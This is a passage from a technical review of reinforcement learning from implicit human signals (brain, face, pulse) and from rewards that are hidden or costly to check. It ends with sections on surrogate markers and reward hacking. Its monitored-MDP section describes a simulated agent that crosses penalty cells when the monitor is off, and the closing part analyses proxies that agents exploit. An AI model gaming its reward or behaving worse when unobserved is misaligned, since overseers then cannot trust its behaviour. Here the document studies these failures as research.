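Three robot-control papers from 2025 use the same public recordings of 12 people who watched a real robot make mistakes. The first, *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, July 2025), trains a simulated arm to pick up a can and carry it past four obstacles. For each person, it trains a decoder on the other 11 people's recordings, which are labeled as error or no error. The decoder outputs p, the probability that the person saw an error. The arm receives a weighted bonus of 1 − p, plus a reward for success and penalties for collisions.

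In the last third of training, the arm trained with brain signals succeeded in 39% of attempts. It never succeeded with the task reward alone, and it succeeded in 54% of attempts with a hand-designed reward for staying close to an ideal path. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points for the brain-signal agents.

The difference looks large, but Kim and colleagues replayed the old recordings instead of having someone watch this arm, and they do not explain how they matched the recordings to its new actions. If they replayed an error response whenever the arm did something wrong, they already had a rule for what was wrong, and the recordings only added noise to it. If they replayed the recordings in a fixed order, the signal contained no information about the arm's behaviour, and the improvement must have had another cause, such as more varied exploration.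 Shuffling the recordings would help distinguish these explanations, because it would remove the benefit only in the first case.

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, November 2025) varied the weight on the brain signal in a similar task. It used 0.5 − p instead of 1 − p, so the signal adds nothing to the reward when the decoder's output is maximally uncertain (p = 0.5).

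| Weight on the brain signal | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (task reward only) | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

They conclude that a heavy weight makes the arm too cautious. The standard deviations of the success rates were between 32 and 45 percentage points, so small differences between weights may be chance. In the July experiment, 0.7 was the best of the three weights tested (0.1, 0.4 and 0.7), whereas in November a weight of 0.5 did worse than no brain signal. Replacing 1 − p with 0.5 − p should not explain this difference, because subtracting a constant doesn't change the best policy when all episodes have the same length, as they did in July.

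The disagreement matters because the researchers could choose a weight only by measuring success at the task. A designer who cannot observe the reward cannot make that measurement, and would not know whether to use 0.3 or 0.7.

In the November paper, Kim and colleagues also tested robustness across people by training agents with each of the 12 participants' decoders, five times each, with the weight fixed at 0.3. For nearly all participants, the agents learned faster than with the task reward alone, even when the decoder was only moderately accurate. These results are encouraging but not independent, because each decoder was trained on data from the other 11 people, so any two decoders had ten training participants in common.

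The December item, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), is a master's thesis. Kim is also first author on the other two items. The thesis reports the July experiment again with the same table of results, so it adds no evidence.

### Near-infrared imaging

Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*. A headband shines light into the front of the head and detects changes in blood flow, which are slower than the electrical responses that EEG records. Their decoders follow *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025), which proposed mapping these signals to degrees of agent performance.

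The data came from 21 people who watched or controlled a simulated robot as it fetched and placed a cube. When people only watched, about half of the robot's actions were deliberately poor. The researchers labelled each action by comparing it with what a near-optimal policy would have done. Decoders that sorted actions into good and bad had F1 scores of 0.67 to 0.72. (The maximum F1 score is 1, and a high score means that a decoder finds most cases of a class and raises few false alarms.) Decoders that sorted actions into three grades had lower scores, between 0.47 and 0.50.

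Santaniello and colleagues kept the task reward and tried three ways of adding the decoded signal:

- Adding it to the reward had little or no effect.
- Using it to decide which past experiences the agent should study more often gave a modest improvement.
- Adding it to the target, the estimate of long-run return towards which the agent adjusts its predictions, gave the largest improvement.

In an ordinary update, the target is the reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, so adding the same number to either should have the same effect. Here the numbers probably differed, because the method adds the average reward for the decoded class in one case and the average long-run value in the other, and long-run values can be much larger than single rewards. The result therefore does not show that brain signals are inherently better evidence about long-run value than about reward.

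A test with artificial noise gives better evidence that the signal mattered. When the researchers corrupted more of the decoder's outputs, the agent's advantage over one without the signal shrank. The robot-arm results above lack this control.

Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may not match what the participants thought. If a participant mistook a good action for a blunder, the decoder learned to treat that person's disapproval as a sign of good performance.

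### EEG and generative models

A person's own ratings avoid this problem. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) showed ten people 130 generated images each, with the prompts that produced them. The participants marked each image as satisfying or not, then rated it again. The researchers discarded inconsistent answers and trained a decoder on the rest. Their best model predicted 80.7% of the ratings correctly.

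When the decoder predicts dissatisfaction, a language model rewrites the prompt and the image generator runs again, until the decoder predicts satisfaction or the system reaches a limit on attempts. This process does not train the generator. Zhang and colleagues report that average satisfaction rose.

Like the error detector discussed earlier, this decoder is less reliable when the state it detects is rare. If only one image in five is satisfying, a decoder that classifies 80% of each kind correctly will be wrong about half of the images it labels satisfying. Discarding inconsistent ratings may also have made the test easier than real use, where people are often undecided.

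The intended users are people who have difficulty speaking or moving, but the participants were healthy. The researchers also cut each recording to the two seconds ending 0.3 seconds before the participant pressed a button. For users who cannot press a button, the system would need another way to find the right part of the recording.

### Faces of people with money at stake

For *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Cui, Zhang and colleagues filmed 17 participants watching a simulated taxi. The taxi earned $6 for picking up a passenger, and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. Each participant's pay depended on these earnings, so the researchers could assume that the participant's reward matched the taxi's. They told participants only that they were recording reactions for research, so that nobody would try to teach the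 agent through facial expressions.

Before training a decoder, six of the authors tested whether faces contained enough information. They watched each observer's face beside a version of the game that hid what the three objects were, then ranked the objects by value. Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings, from −1 for complete reversal to 1 for a perfect match. The six authors averaged 0.209, or about 60% of pairs ordered correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The best scored 0.569, or about 78% of pairs, and was the only one whose result remained significant after a correction for testing six people.

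This small test is closer to discovery than most of the automated ones, because the researchers had no labelled faces from the task. But they already knew what frowns and nods usually mean, so they did not have to work out the direction of the signal from the recordings.

The researchers then trained a network to predict the reward from facial movements and head motion, using the known payoffs as labels. It ranked the objects significantly better than chance on unseen episodes from the same 17 people. Frowns tended to follow losses, and nods tended to follow gains. Smiles were among the most common reactions but were not strongly related to either, although several earlier projects had treated every smile as approval. Reactions to losing $1 and losing $5 looked much alike, so faces were better evidence of whether an event was good or bad than of how bad it was.

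Networks trained to predict long-run value, surprise or the advantage of one action over another did no better than always predicting the average. Cui and colleagues suspect that this was partly because neighbouring moments look almost the same on film but can have different labels. Faces may therefore still carry information about these quantities.

In a live test, the taxi received no task reward. It tracked the probabilities of the six possible ways of assigning the three payoffs to the three objects, updated them after each reaction, and acted on the most likely assignment. The pandemic had forced the authors to run the test informally at home, with ten unpaid friends as observers. The taxi earned more than a random policy would in nine of the ten sessions. In seven, the assignment it finally ranked most likely led to the best behaviour. Two of the six assignments give passengers the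 highest payoff, so random guessing would pick one of them in seven or more sessions only about 2% of the time.

The decoder also transferred to another task. Fourteen of the original observers watched a robot arm sort cans for recycling, again with money at stake. Cui and colleagues averaged the decoder's scores over each movement and over all observers, and used the averages to rank eight movements. The ranking agreed with the true payoffs at τ = 0.70 (p = 0.034). The test covered only eight movements, and the decoder had already been used on these observers, but it received no labels from the second task.

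### A driver's pulse

*Visceral Machines* (McDuff and Kapoor, 2018) used the pulse in the fingertip as a signal, without ever calibrating it against good and bad events. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the fingertips. When a person is startled or anxious, the body diverts blood elsewhere and this pulse becomes smaller. Four people each drove a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes while a finger sensor recorded their pulse. A network learned to predict the size of the pulse, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the view through the windscreen.

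A learning agent then received

λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse,

where λ is the weight on the task. The researchers did not label any scene as dangerous. They assumed the direction, namely that a small pulse means danger and that the agent should avoid it. Excitement can also change the pulse, so the same rule could steer an agent away from whatever a thrill-seeking passenger enjoys.

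In three tasks (driving fast, driving far and reaching a goal), a mixture of the two rewards worked better than the task reward alone, and a λ of about 0.25 was often best. When the task reward had little weight, the car avoided crashes by hardly moving. The pulse signal reflected drivers' concern for safety but not their desire to get somewhere.

Part of the benefit may be unrelated to the drivers, because the predicted pulse was never negative and a crash ended the episode, so the pulse rewarded survival as an added constant would. McDuff and Kapoor partly addressed this by replacing the pulse with a reward between 0 and 1 that rose with distance from the wall. The agent trained on the predicted pulse did better, which suggests that the pulse contained information beyond survival and distance. The main results use the network for a single driver, whose pulse was the hardest of the four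 to predict, but McDuff and Kapoor report similar results for the others.

### What would test discovery

| Study | What the decoder learned from | Did the agent also receive a task reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Right and wrong moves in an easy game | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues (July) and Kim and colleagues (November) | A robot's labelled errors | Yes |
| Santaniello and colleagues | Actions graded by a near-optimal policy | Yes |
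| Zhang and colleagues | People's own ratings | No, but nobody trained the generator |
| Cui and colleagues | Events with known payoffs | Not in the live test |
| McDuff and Kapoor | Pulse recordings without labels for good or bad | Yes, except in comparison runs |

The live taxi test comes closest to discovering an unobserved reward, since facial reactions were the agent's only feedback. But the agent already knew the three payoffs and only had to work out which object had which payoff. Its decoder had also learned to interpret facial reactions using data from people whose payoffs the researchers knew.

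To test whether an agent can discover a reward, researchers need one that they can use to score the agent afterwards but do not use to train it. For example, a computer could secretly choose one of ten symbols for each observer and pay that observer a dollar whenever the agent selects it. The observer would know the winning symbol, but the agent would receive only live recordings of the observer's brain or face, with no task reward and no decoder trained on labelled examples. It would have to work out the symbol and the meaning of the signal together, using an assumption such as that random choices rarely succeed.

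The required signal quality may be achievable. In an analysis of 12 people, Xu and colleagues' decoder recognised an average of 73% of wrong moves and 70% of right ones. If the decoder outputs 1 when it detects no error and 0 otherwise, its output averages 0.70 after a success and 0.27 after a failure, a difference of 0.43. Choosing the winning symbol every time would then beat random choice by 0.9 × 0.43 ≈ 0.39 in decoded reward, while a reversed decoder and policy could never beat it by more than 0.1. The agent would need about 2,400 random choices, according to the formula for the initial phase of E2G, the algorithm for learning without labels. That would take an hour at one choice every 1.5 seconds. This estimate is optimistic because the formula omits a logarithmic factor and an agent without labels might not find a decoder this good.

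The researchers would have to fix every setting before looking at the winning symbols, including any weights like those that differed between the two robot-arm experiments. With 20 observers, an agent guessing at random would find five or more of the symbols only about 4% of the time. A second agent should receive recordings from an observer with a different winning symbol. If the second agent found the first observer's symbol just as often, the recordings could not explain the first agent's success.

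The experiment also needs a control for surprise, because brain responses to errors may partly reflect it. Under random choice, the winning symbol appears only one time in ten, so a decoder that detects surprising events would appear to detect success. The researchers could check this by running later sessions in which the winning symbol appears nine times in ten. A decoder of surprise would then mark failures as successes.

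## Rewards that can be checked only sometimes or at a cost

The agents in these experiments received a signal whatever they did. In many tasks, an agent learns about its reward only if it acts to check it, and checking may reduce that reward. For instance, the music device could ask the listener to rate a song, but the question would interrupt the music. We then need to know what the agent can learn and how much reward it has to give up to learn it.

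### Rewards with an unbiased test

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) starts with a problem that no learner can solve. An agent has two actions. One leads to a state with a reward of 1 and the other to a state with a reward of 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Every state looks the same to it, so it can never learn which action it should always take.

Nothing in this problem is irreversible, and the agent knows what each state is worth. At γ = 0.9, an agent that knew the right action would get a return of 9.5, from 1/2 in the starting state and 1 at every later step. If the agent instead replaces the unseen reward with its expected value, which is 1/2 at every step when both hypotheses are equally likely, learning the right action appears to have no benefit, because every policy then has an expected return of 5.

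Kosoy's remedy is to allow only rewards that depend on what some experiment could reveal. She describes a state by the probabilities of everything the agent could observe from then on, for every way it might act. Two states with the same probabilities count as one, so they must have the same reward. The reward must also be continuous. The reward of a random mixture of states must equal the average of their rewards, because no experiment can distinguish the mixture from a single state with the same probabilities.

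She proves that a reward meets these conditions exactly when it has an unbiased test, which is an experiment that the agent can carry out, that eventually ends, and whose average score equals the reward of the state in which it began. Conversely, if the scores of such an experiment are bounded, its average score from each starting state is a reward of this kind. For rewards between 0 and 1, Kosoy's proof uses scores between −2 and 2. A single score can therefore fall outside the range of possible rewards, like the corrected sensor readings of 1.4 and −0.6, even though the average is right.

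Kosoy illustrates the idea with Clippy, an imaginary machine that wants to make paperclips inside a closed box. Clippy pulls levers that move tools in the box and hears sounds that give some indication of the results. It can open a shutter to look, but opening it makes the tools move chaotically and ruin whatever they have made. Clippy therefore has to look occasionally to learn which levers work, but keep the shutter closed most of the time so that some paperclips survive.

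Suppose the box contains a paperclip with probability p, and Clippy gets only one look before the contents are ruined. If the reward is p, Clippy can test it without bias by opening the shutter and scoring 1 for a paperclip and 0 otherwise. If the reward is p², there is no unbiased test. A box with p = 0.5 has a reward of 0.25, while a box equally likely to have p = 0 or p = 1 has an average reward of 0.5. Both boxes show a paperclip half the time, so any score based on one look has the same average for both.

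The reward can also be hidden when the state is fully visible. In another of Kosoy's examples, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can tell the metals apart by sight but doesn't know which is heavier until it weighs a ball. For problems of this kind, she proves that the average regret per step shrinks at least as fast as the cube root of 1 − γ as γ approaches 1, apart from a logarithmic factor. The corresponding bound for visible rewards shrinks with the square root. At γ = 0.999, the cube root is 0.1 and the square root is about 0.03. The bound for hidden rewards also rises with the time a test takes.

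These results assume that the agent knows how to score its experiments. The robot knows that a higher reading on the scales means a heavier ball, but a music device that didn't know whether "wicked" was praise would gain nothing from asking for a rating. The definition also leaves out some reasonable goals. Kosoy notes that it doesn't seem to cover a bodyguard robot that must destroy itself to save a client. A destroyed robot can't test whether the client survived.

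### Tables of losses and signals

*Partial monitoring* is a simpler setting with the same difficulty, in which actions do not affect later rounds. The learner has one table that gives the loss for each action and outcome, and another that gives the signal it will see. In each round, the learner picks an action and sees only the signal. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single action. The outcomes may follow any sequence, even one an adversary chose in advance.

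*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) gives the example of a spam filter that can label an email or say "don't know". A wrong label has a loss of 1. Saying "don't know" has a loss of c, but it is the only action whose signal depends on the email.

| Action | Loss if spam | Loss if not spam | Signal if spam | Signal if not spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label as spam | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
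| Label as not spam | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Say "don't know" | c | c | 1 | 2 |

To choose between two actions a and b, the filter needs to estimate only the difference between their losses. It can do so if there are numbers v(k, f), one for each action k and signal f, such that for every outcome i

Σₖ v(k, signal from k under i) = loss of a under i − loss of b under i.

Let a be the label "spam" and b the label "not spam". The difference in loss is −1 if the email is spam and +1 if it is not. The equation holds for both outcomes if v is −1 for "don't know" with signal 1, +1 for "don't know" with signal 2, and 0 for everything else.

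Suppose the filter outputs "don't know" in a random 10% of rounds. It multiplies the score from each of those rounds by 10 and records 0 for the others. If 70% of emails are spam, the average over all rounds is 0.1 × 10 × (−0.7 + 0.3) = −0.4, which is the true difference in loss.

Without the third action, the filter receives the same signal for both outcomes. The left side of the equation is then the same for both, while the right side is −1 for one and +1 for the other, so no v satisfies the equation in both cases.

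The minimum growth rate of regret depends on which actions the learner must use to estimate differences in loss. A game is *globally observable* if the learner can estimate the difference in loss between any two actions that might be best, using any actions. It is *locally observable* if, for any two actions that can tie for the lowest loss, the learner can estimate the difference using only actions that also have the lowest loss whenever those two tie for it. These conditions divide all finite games into four classes.

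| Class | Condition | Growth of worst-case regret over n rounds | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is always best | 0 | c = 0 |
| Easy | Locally observable | √n, up to a logarithmic factor | c above 0 and up to 1/2 |
| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | n^(2/3) | c above 1/2 |
| Hopeless | Not globally observable | n | No "don't know" action |

If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, regret over a million rounds is about 1,000 in an easy game, 10,000 in a hard one and a million in a hopeless one.

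In hard games, as in E2G, regret grows as n^(2/3) because every look gives up a fixed amount of reward. In easy games, a look gives up less. Suppose the average losses of two actions differ by Δ and a look adds only about Δ to the regret. The learner needs about 1/Δ² looks to tell which action is better, so looking adds about 1/Δ in total, while choosing the worse action in all n rounds adds about nΔ. The worst value of Δ makes these two amounts equal, which happens when Δ is about n^(−1/2) and the regret is about √n.

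At c = 0.6, "don't know" is never the best action. When about half of the emails are spam, either label loses about 0.5 per email, so each look adds about 0.1 to the loss. At c = 0.4, "don't know" is the best action if between 40% and 60% of emails are spam. It nearly ties with a label only when the share is close to 40% or 60%, where a look adds almost nothing to the loss.

Bartók and colleagues sorted almost all finite games into these classes in 2014. Lattimore and Szepesvári completed the classification by covering actions that are never the only best choice but may still be informative, such as "don't know" when c is exactly 1/2. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) obtains the same three non-zero rates in a linear version of the problem.

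The learner may be able to find the best action without learning its loss. Suppose the listener's mood, which the device never observes, raises or lowers their enjoyment of two tracks equally. If the listener says after each song whether they would have preferred the other one, and the difference in enjoyment between the tracks is constant, the device can estimate the difference in loss. That is enough to choose the better track, even though the device can't estimate either loss.

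The device does need to know the signal table, which interaction-grounded learning replaces with other assumptions, such as that random actions mostly fail.

### Paying for each look

In active reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward at every step but sees it only if it accepts a fixed deduction from its total reward. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented in 2016) begins with the case where actions have no later effects. This is a partial monitoring game in which the agent can take each action with or without observing its reward. An action always earns less, by the full deduction, when the agent observes its reward, so the game is hard and the worst-case regret over n steps grows as n^(2/3).

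In this setting, the agent should make all its checks of the reward at the start. If it skips a check now, it will have the same information at the next step but less time to use what a check would reveal. So if a check isn't worthwhile now, it won't be worthwhile later.

Deciding when to stop checking the reward is harder. Many learning algorithms explore by *optimism*, which means choosing the action whose reward could plausibly be highest. An agent can use optimism to choose an action but not to decide when to check, because checking never increases the reward from the current step. Estimating the value of one check at a time also fails. Suppose the listener has rated two songs ten times each, and liked the first seven times and the second five times. One more rating can raise the second song's average only to 6/11, or about 0.55, and can lower the first song's only to 7/11, or about 0.64.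 No single rating could change the device's choice, so a device that considers only the next rating will stop asking, although 20 more ratings might well show that the second song is better.

Krueger and colleagues therefore estimate how many looks in a row it would take to change which option the agent favours. In the example, their formula gives 10 looks, which would deduct 20 from the agent's total reward at 2 per look. The agent looks if this total deduction is less than a tuning constant times the regret it expects from committing to its current favourite now. With the constant set to 1 and an expected regret of 0.01 per step, the device would keep looking with 10,000 steps left and stop with 1,000 left. In simulations, this rule never quite beat the best competing method at any one deduction per look, but it was more reliable across the range of deductions.

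When actions affect later states, some rewards aren't worth checking. Every game of chess begins with the same board, so the reward for that position cannot affect which policy is best. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a long corridor that splits in two at the end, where the agent should check only the two end states. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) contrasts a late fork with one at the start, where every later reward matters to the first choice and the agent should check them all. An agent can learn how its actions change the state without checking any rewards, so it may be best to explore the corridor first and then decide which rewards to check.

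Occasional ratings could also calibrate a signal that is easy to collect. Suppose the listener rates 400 songs and likes half of them. The device can then estimate how often its on-off sensor fires after a liked song and after a disliked one, with standard errors of about 0.03. If those rates are the same for all songs, the device can then rely on the sensor without asking for more ratings. But if every song has its own rates, the device needs about 400 ratings for each song. Those ratings alone show how often the listener likes each song, with a standard error of at most 0.025, so the device no longer needs the sensor.

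### When a monitor controls what the agent sees

An agent can't always observe a reward on demand, even if it is willing to accept a penalty. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes a corridor with a small coin at one end and a large one at the other. The agent can see what a coin is worth only if it first pushes a button, which carries a penalty. The best policy is to collect the large coin without pushing the button, but an agent that never pushes it can't learn which coin is worth more.

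*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) models such cases with two linked processes. The environment produces the reward, and a separate monitor, with its own states, actions and costs, determines whether the agent sees it. The agent has to maximise the environment's total reward minus the monitor's costs, including the rewards it doesn't see. For example, if a household robot spills water, the spill is just as bad when its owner is out and can't complain.

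Separating the two processes matters because an agent can easily misinterpret missing rewards. Suppose it can move back and forth between rooms A and B, where each round trip brings rewards of −10 and +2, or between B and C, where each round trip brings −1 and +1. It can ask to see the reward at any step without penalty. If it counts unseen rewards as zero, it will ask to see the +2 but not the −10, and conclude that each trip between A and B is worth 2. The trip is actually worth −8, which is worse than the 0 it would get from a trip between B and C.

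Parisi and colleagues tested five versions of Q-learning on small grids. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal, −10 for entering the penalty cells that some grids had, and −0.2 for each monitored step. When the agent counted unseen rewards as zero, it walked over the penalty cells with the monitor off. When it ignored steps with unseen rewards, it kept requesting monitoring and never learned how to act without it. Two versions that learned separate values for the environment and the monitor failed only on the grid where the agent had to press a button to switch the monitor on or off.

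The fifth version learned a reward model by averaging the rewards it had seen for each state and action in the environment. It used that average whenever the monitor didn't show the reward. It found the best policy on all three grids. An agent that always saw its rewards learned faster, up to twice as fast when the rewards were noisy.

Parisi and colleagues prove that this method finds the best policy in any finite problem under three conditions:

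- the agent can get from any combined state of the environment and monitor to any other;
- for every environment state and action, the monitor shows the reward at least some of the time;
- the monitor is truthful, so it shows either the true reward or nothing.

### Solvable and unsolvable cases

Some problems violate the second condition because the monitor never shows certain rewards. Parisi and colleagues call two problems *indistinguishable* if every policy produces the same observations in both, with the same probabilities. A problem is *solvable* if a single policy is optimal in every problem indistinguishable from it, and *unsolvable* otherwise. This resembles the earlier test for harmless ambiguity, which requires a single policy to be optimal under every reward that fits the data.

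The comparison must be limited to truthful monitors. Otherwise, the reversal argument would apply to the monitor as it does to an unknown link, and almost no problem would be solvable.

A problem can be solvable even if the agent never sees some of its rewards. For example, the starting state's reward doesn't affect which policy is best if every policy visits that state exactly once and the reward doesn't depend on the action. But suppose the agent never sees the reward of one cell on a grid, which could be +1 or −1. The agent should visit the cell in the first case and avoid it in the second, so the problem is unsolvable, though the agent can still learn to reach a goal whose reward it does see. In a problem that Parisi and colleagues call *hopeless*, such as one where the monitor never shows any reward, the agent can learn nothing about the environment's rewards.

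For problems that are unsolvable but not hopeless, they suggest the policy with the highest worst-case return across the cases the agent cannot tell apart. On the grid, this policy goes to the goal and avoids the hidden cell. Lazzati and Metelli's approach, which minimises the worst-case loss relative to the best option, can recommend something different. Suppose a known track gives 0 and a hidden one gives either −1 or +10. The known track has the highest worst-case reward, but minimising the worst-case loss favours the hidden track, because choosing it could lose at most 1, while choosing the known track could lose 10.

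### Guessing rewards that the monitor never shows

A learned reward model can generalize beyond the rewards it has observed by assuming that similar situations have similar rewards. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) replaces the table of averages with a neural network and trains a simulated robot to water plants in a room. The robot receives a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor.

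In one experiment, the robot saw its rewards only in the left half of the room. The problem is formally unsolvable, because a world where plants on the right should stay dry would produce the same observations. The robot nevertheless watered plants on both sides and earned similar rewards on each. The network's average squared error in the right half was 1.004 times its error in the left half.

This is consistent with the definition of unsolvable, which allows the reward in each unseen state to be anything. Using the network in effect adds the assumption that a plant on the right has the same reward as one that looks the same on the left. Mohammedalamen and Bowling built the room so that this was true, but the robot could not check it. They note that success depends on how the states are represented, how well the network generalises and how regular the rewards are.

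They then added four cacti to the right half, where watering a cactus gave a reward of −1. The robot's input marked cacti differently from ordinary plants, but the robot had never seen a reward for watering a cactus. It watered cacti about as often as it watered ordinary plants. The network's error was now more than two billion times as large where rewards were hidden as where they were visible. The ratio is this large mainly because the error in the visible half must have been almost zero, since predicting +1 instead of −1 gives a squared error of only 4.

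To make the robot more cautious, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. At each training step, their most cautious method draws ten of these models and improves the policy using the one under which it scores lowest. If the models' predictions differ for an unfamiliar plant, the robot tends to leave it alone.

They tested this in a third room, with five unfamiliar kinds of plant in the half without visible rewards. With the ordinary reward model, the robot watered one kind about 4.0 times per episode (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 8.0), compared with 3.3 times for ordinary plants in the other half. It probably watered this kind more often because the plant's code was the exact opposite of the code for a cactus. With the cautious policy, the robot watered this kind about 0.8 times per episode and watered ordinary plants slightly more often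 than before.

A cautious robot may fail to water an unfamiliar plant that needs it. Caution also protects the robot only when the models disagree, since using the worst of the ten models doesn't help if all ten make the same mistake. In this third room, the robot could see the penalty for watering cacti in the left half, so the models had learned that some plants should stay dry. The test therefore does not show that caution would have saved the cacti in the second room, where every reward the robot saw for watering a dry plant was positive.

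## Whether the signal still tracks the reward once it is optimised

In the 1980s, doctors often gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats. Patients with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, so having fewer seemed a good sign. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs saved lives. After checking that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, the investigators randomly assigned 1,498 patients to encainide, flecainide or a placebo. They reported in 1991 that 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died over an average of ten months (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%).

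Extra heartbeats did predict death, and doctors were right that fewer were better. The proxy failed when doctors began to choose treatments for their effect on it. A learning agent makes choices this way systematically, because it searches for whatever raises its signal.

### The surrogate paradox

Medical researchers call a measurement that stands in for an outcome a surrogate. In the surrogate paradox, which Chen, Geng and Jia named in 2007, a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with better outcomes, but the treatment makes outcomes worse.

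*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) traces the paradox to unmeasured factors that influence both the surrogate and the outcome. The paradox can occur even if improving the surrogate causes better outcomes on average. Suppose low blood pressure raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points in 80% of patients and lowers it by 30 points in the other 20%, who are frail. The average effect is a gain of 2 points. Now suppose a drug lowers blood pressure only in frail patients and affects survival only through blood pressure. The drug improves the surrogate in a fifth of patients but reduces overall survival by 0.2 × 30 = 6 points.

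*On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) defines a version of the surrogate paradox for individuals, in which a treatment worsens the outcome for more people than it worsens the surrogate for. The blood-pressure drug worsens nobody's surrogate, but at least 6% of patients die who would have lived without it.

VanderWeele showed in 2013 that a positive association between surrogate and outcome does not generally preserve the direction of a treatment's effect, as *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) recounts. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together exclude the paradox, and credits the result to Parast and colleagues (2024):

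1. Under the treatment and under the alternative, people with a better surrogate are more likely to have an outcome above any given level.
2. The surrogate under the treatment stochastically dominates the surrogate under the alternative.
3. At any given surrogate value, an outcome above any given level is at least as likely under the treatment as under the alternative.

These conditions are enough because the change from the alternative to the treatment can be made in two steps. The first gives people on the alternative the treatment's surrogate values. This moves them towards better values, by the second condition, which improves their outcomes, by the first. The next step replaces the outcomes at each surrogate value with the treatment's own, which cannot make outcomes worse, by the third condition. If the first two conditions held in CAST, the third must have failed, so at some level of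 extra beats, patients on a drug were more likely to die than patients on a placebo with the same level.

The third condition also fails if the music device can control the heating. At any given skin conductance, a listener in a hot room is probably less pleased than one in a cool room, because heat accounts for part of the reading. Checking this would require data on the listener's pleasure in hot rooms. Medical researchers can usually get the equivalent data by counting deaths, but an agent with a latent reward cannot observe that reward directly.

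### When a proxy can never mislead

A drug trial compares a few options, but an agent chooses among a vast number of policies. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy could never mislead any such choice. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be a policy's expected returns under the true reward and the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

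J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy and the true reward are unhackable if switching policies never increases the proxy return while decreasing the true return. The proxy can still give two policies the same return when one is better under the true reward. A trivial proxy that gives every policy the same return also meets the definition, because it never ranks one policy above another.

The main theorem in "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" applies to sets of policies that contain an open set, which roughly means a policy and all small changes to its action probabilities. Two rewards are unhackable on such a set if no switch between its policies increases one reward's expected return while decreasing the other's. If they are unhackable and neither is trivial, meaning neither gives every policy in the set the same expected return, they must rank the policies in the same order.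 When any policy is allowed, an unhackable, non-trivial proxy can therefore differ from the true reward only by potential shaping, redistribution and positive scaling.

The proof is simplest if the agent can toss a coin at the start and commit to one of two policies. The lottery argument for a straight-line relationship then applies to whole policies. If the proxy places a policy at a different point between the worst and best policies than the true reward does, the two rewards will rank that policy differently against some mixture of the worst and best.

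Ordinary policies choose an action separately in each state, so the general proof uses visit counts, the expected discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. Expected return is a linear function of these counts. If two linear functions never rank two points in a small region in opposite orders, and neither is constant there, they rank all points in the same order.

Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies when restricted to policies whose return is within a small distance ε of the best, or to policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets contain open sets.

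By contrast, if a finite set of policies contains at least two with different visit counts, every true reward has a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently. One can find such a proxy by gradually changing the true reward into one that reverses the order of some pair of policies. A pair must tie before its order reverses, so at the first such tie, the proxy ties two policies that the true reward ranks differently but reverses no pair. The changes can be chosen so that the reward never becomes trivial along the way.

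For example, suppose a cleaning robot's owner cares equally about the attic, bedroom and kitchen. If the robot gets a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, it never prefers a worse set of rooms to a better one. If it gets a reward only for the attic, it prefers cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms. Equal rewards for all three rooms are safe if the rooms' true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but not if they are 1, 1.5 and 3, because the robot then prefers cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, to cleaning the kitchen, worth 3.

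These proxies are safe only if the robot is limited to its eight possible plans. If it can also choose among them at random, the proxy that omits the kitchen ranks a 50% chance of cleaning the attic above cleaning the kitchen for certain.

The theorem is less discouraging than it may seem, because a misranked pair of policies counts against a proxy even if no agent would ever choose between them. If three tracks have true rewards of 10, 4 and 0 and signals of 10, 6 and 0, a device that maximises the signal still plays the right track. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, and suggest that later work could weight each mistake by how likely the agent is to encounter it.

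### Staying near a familiar policy

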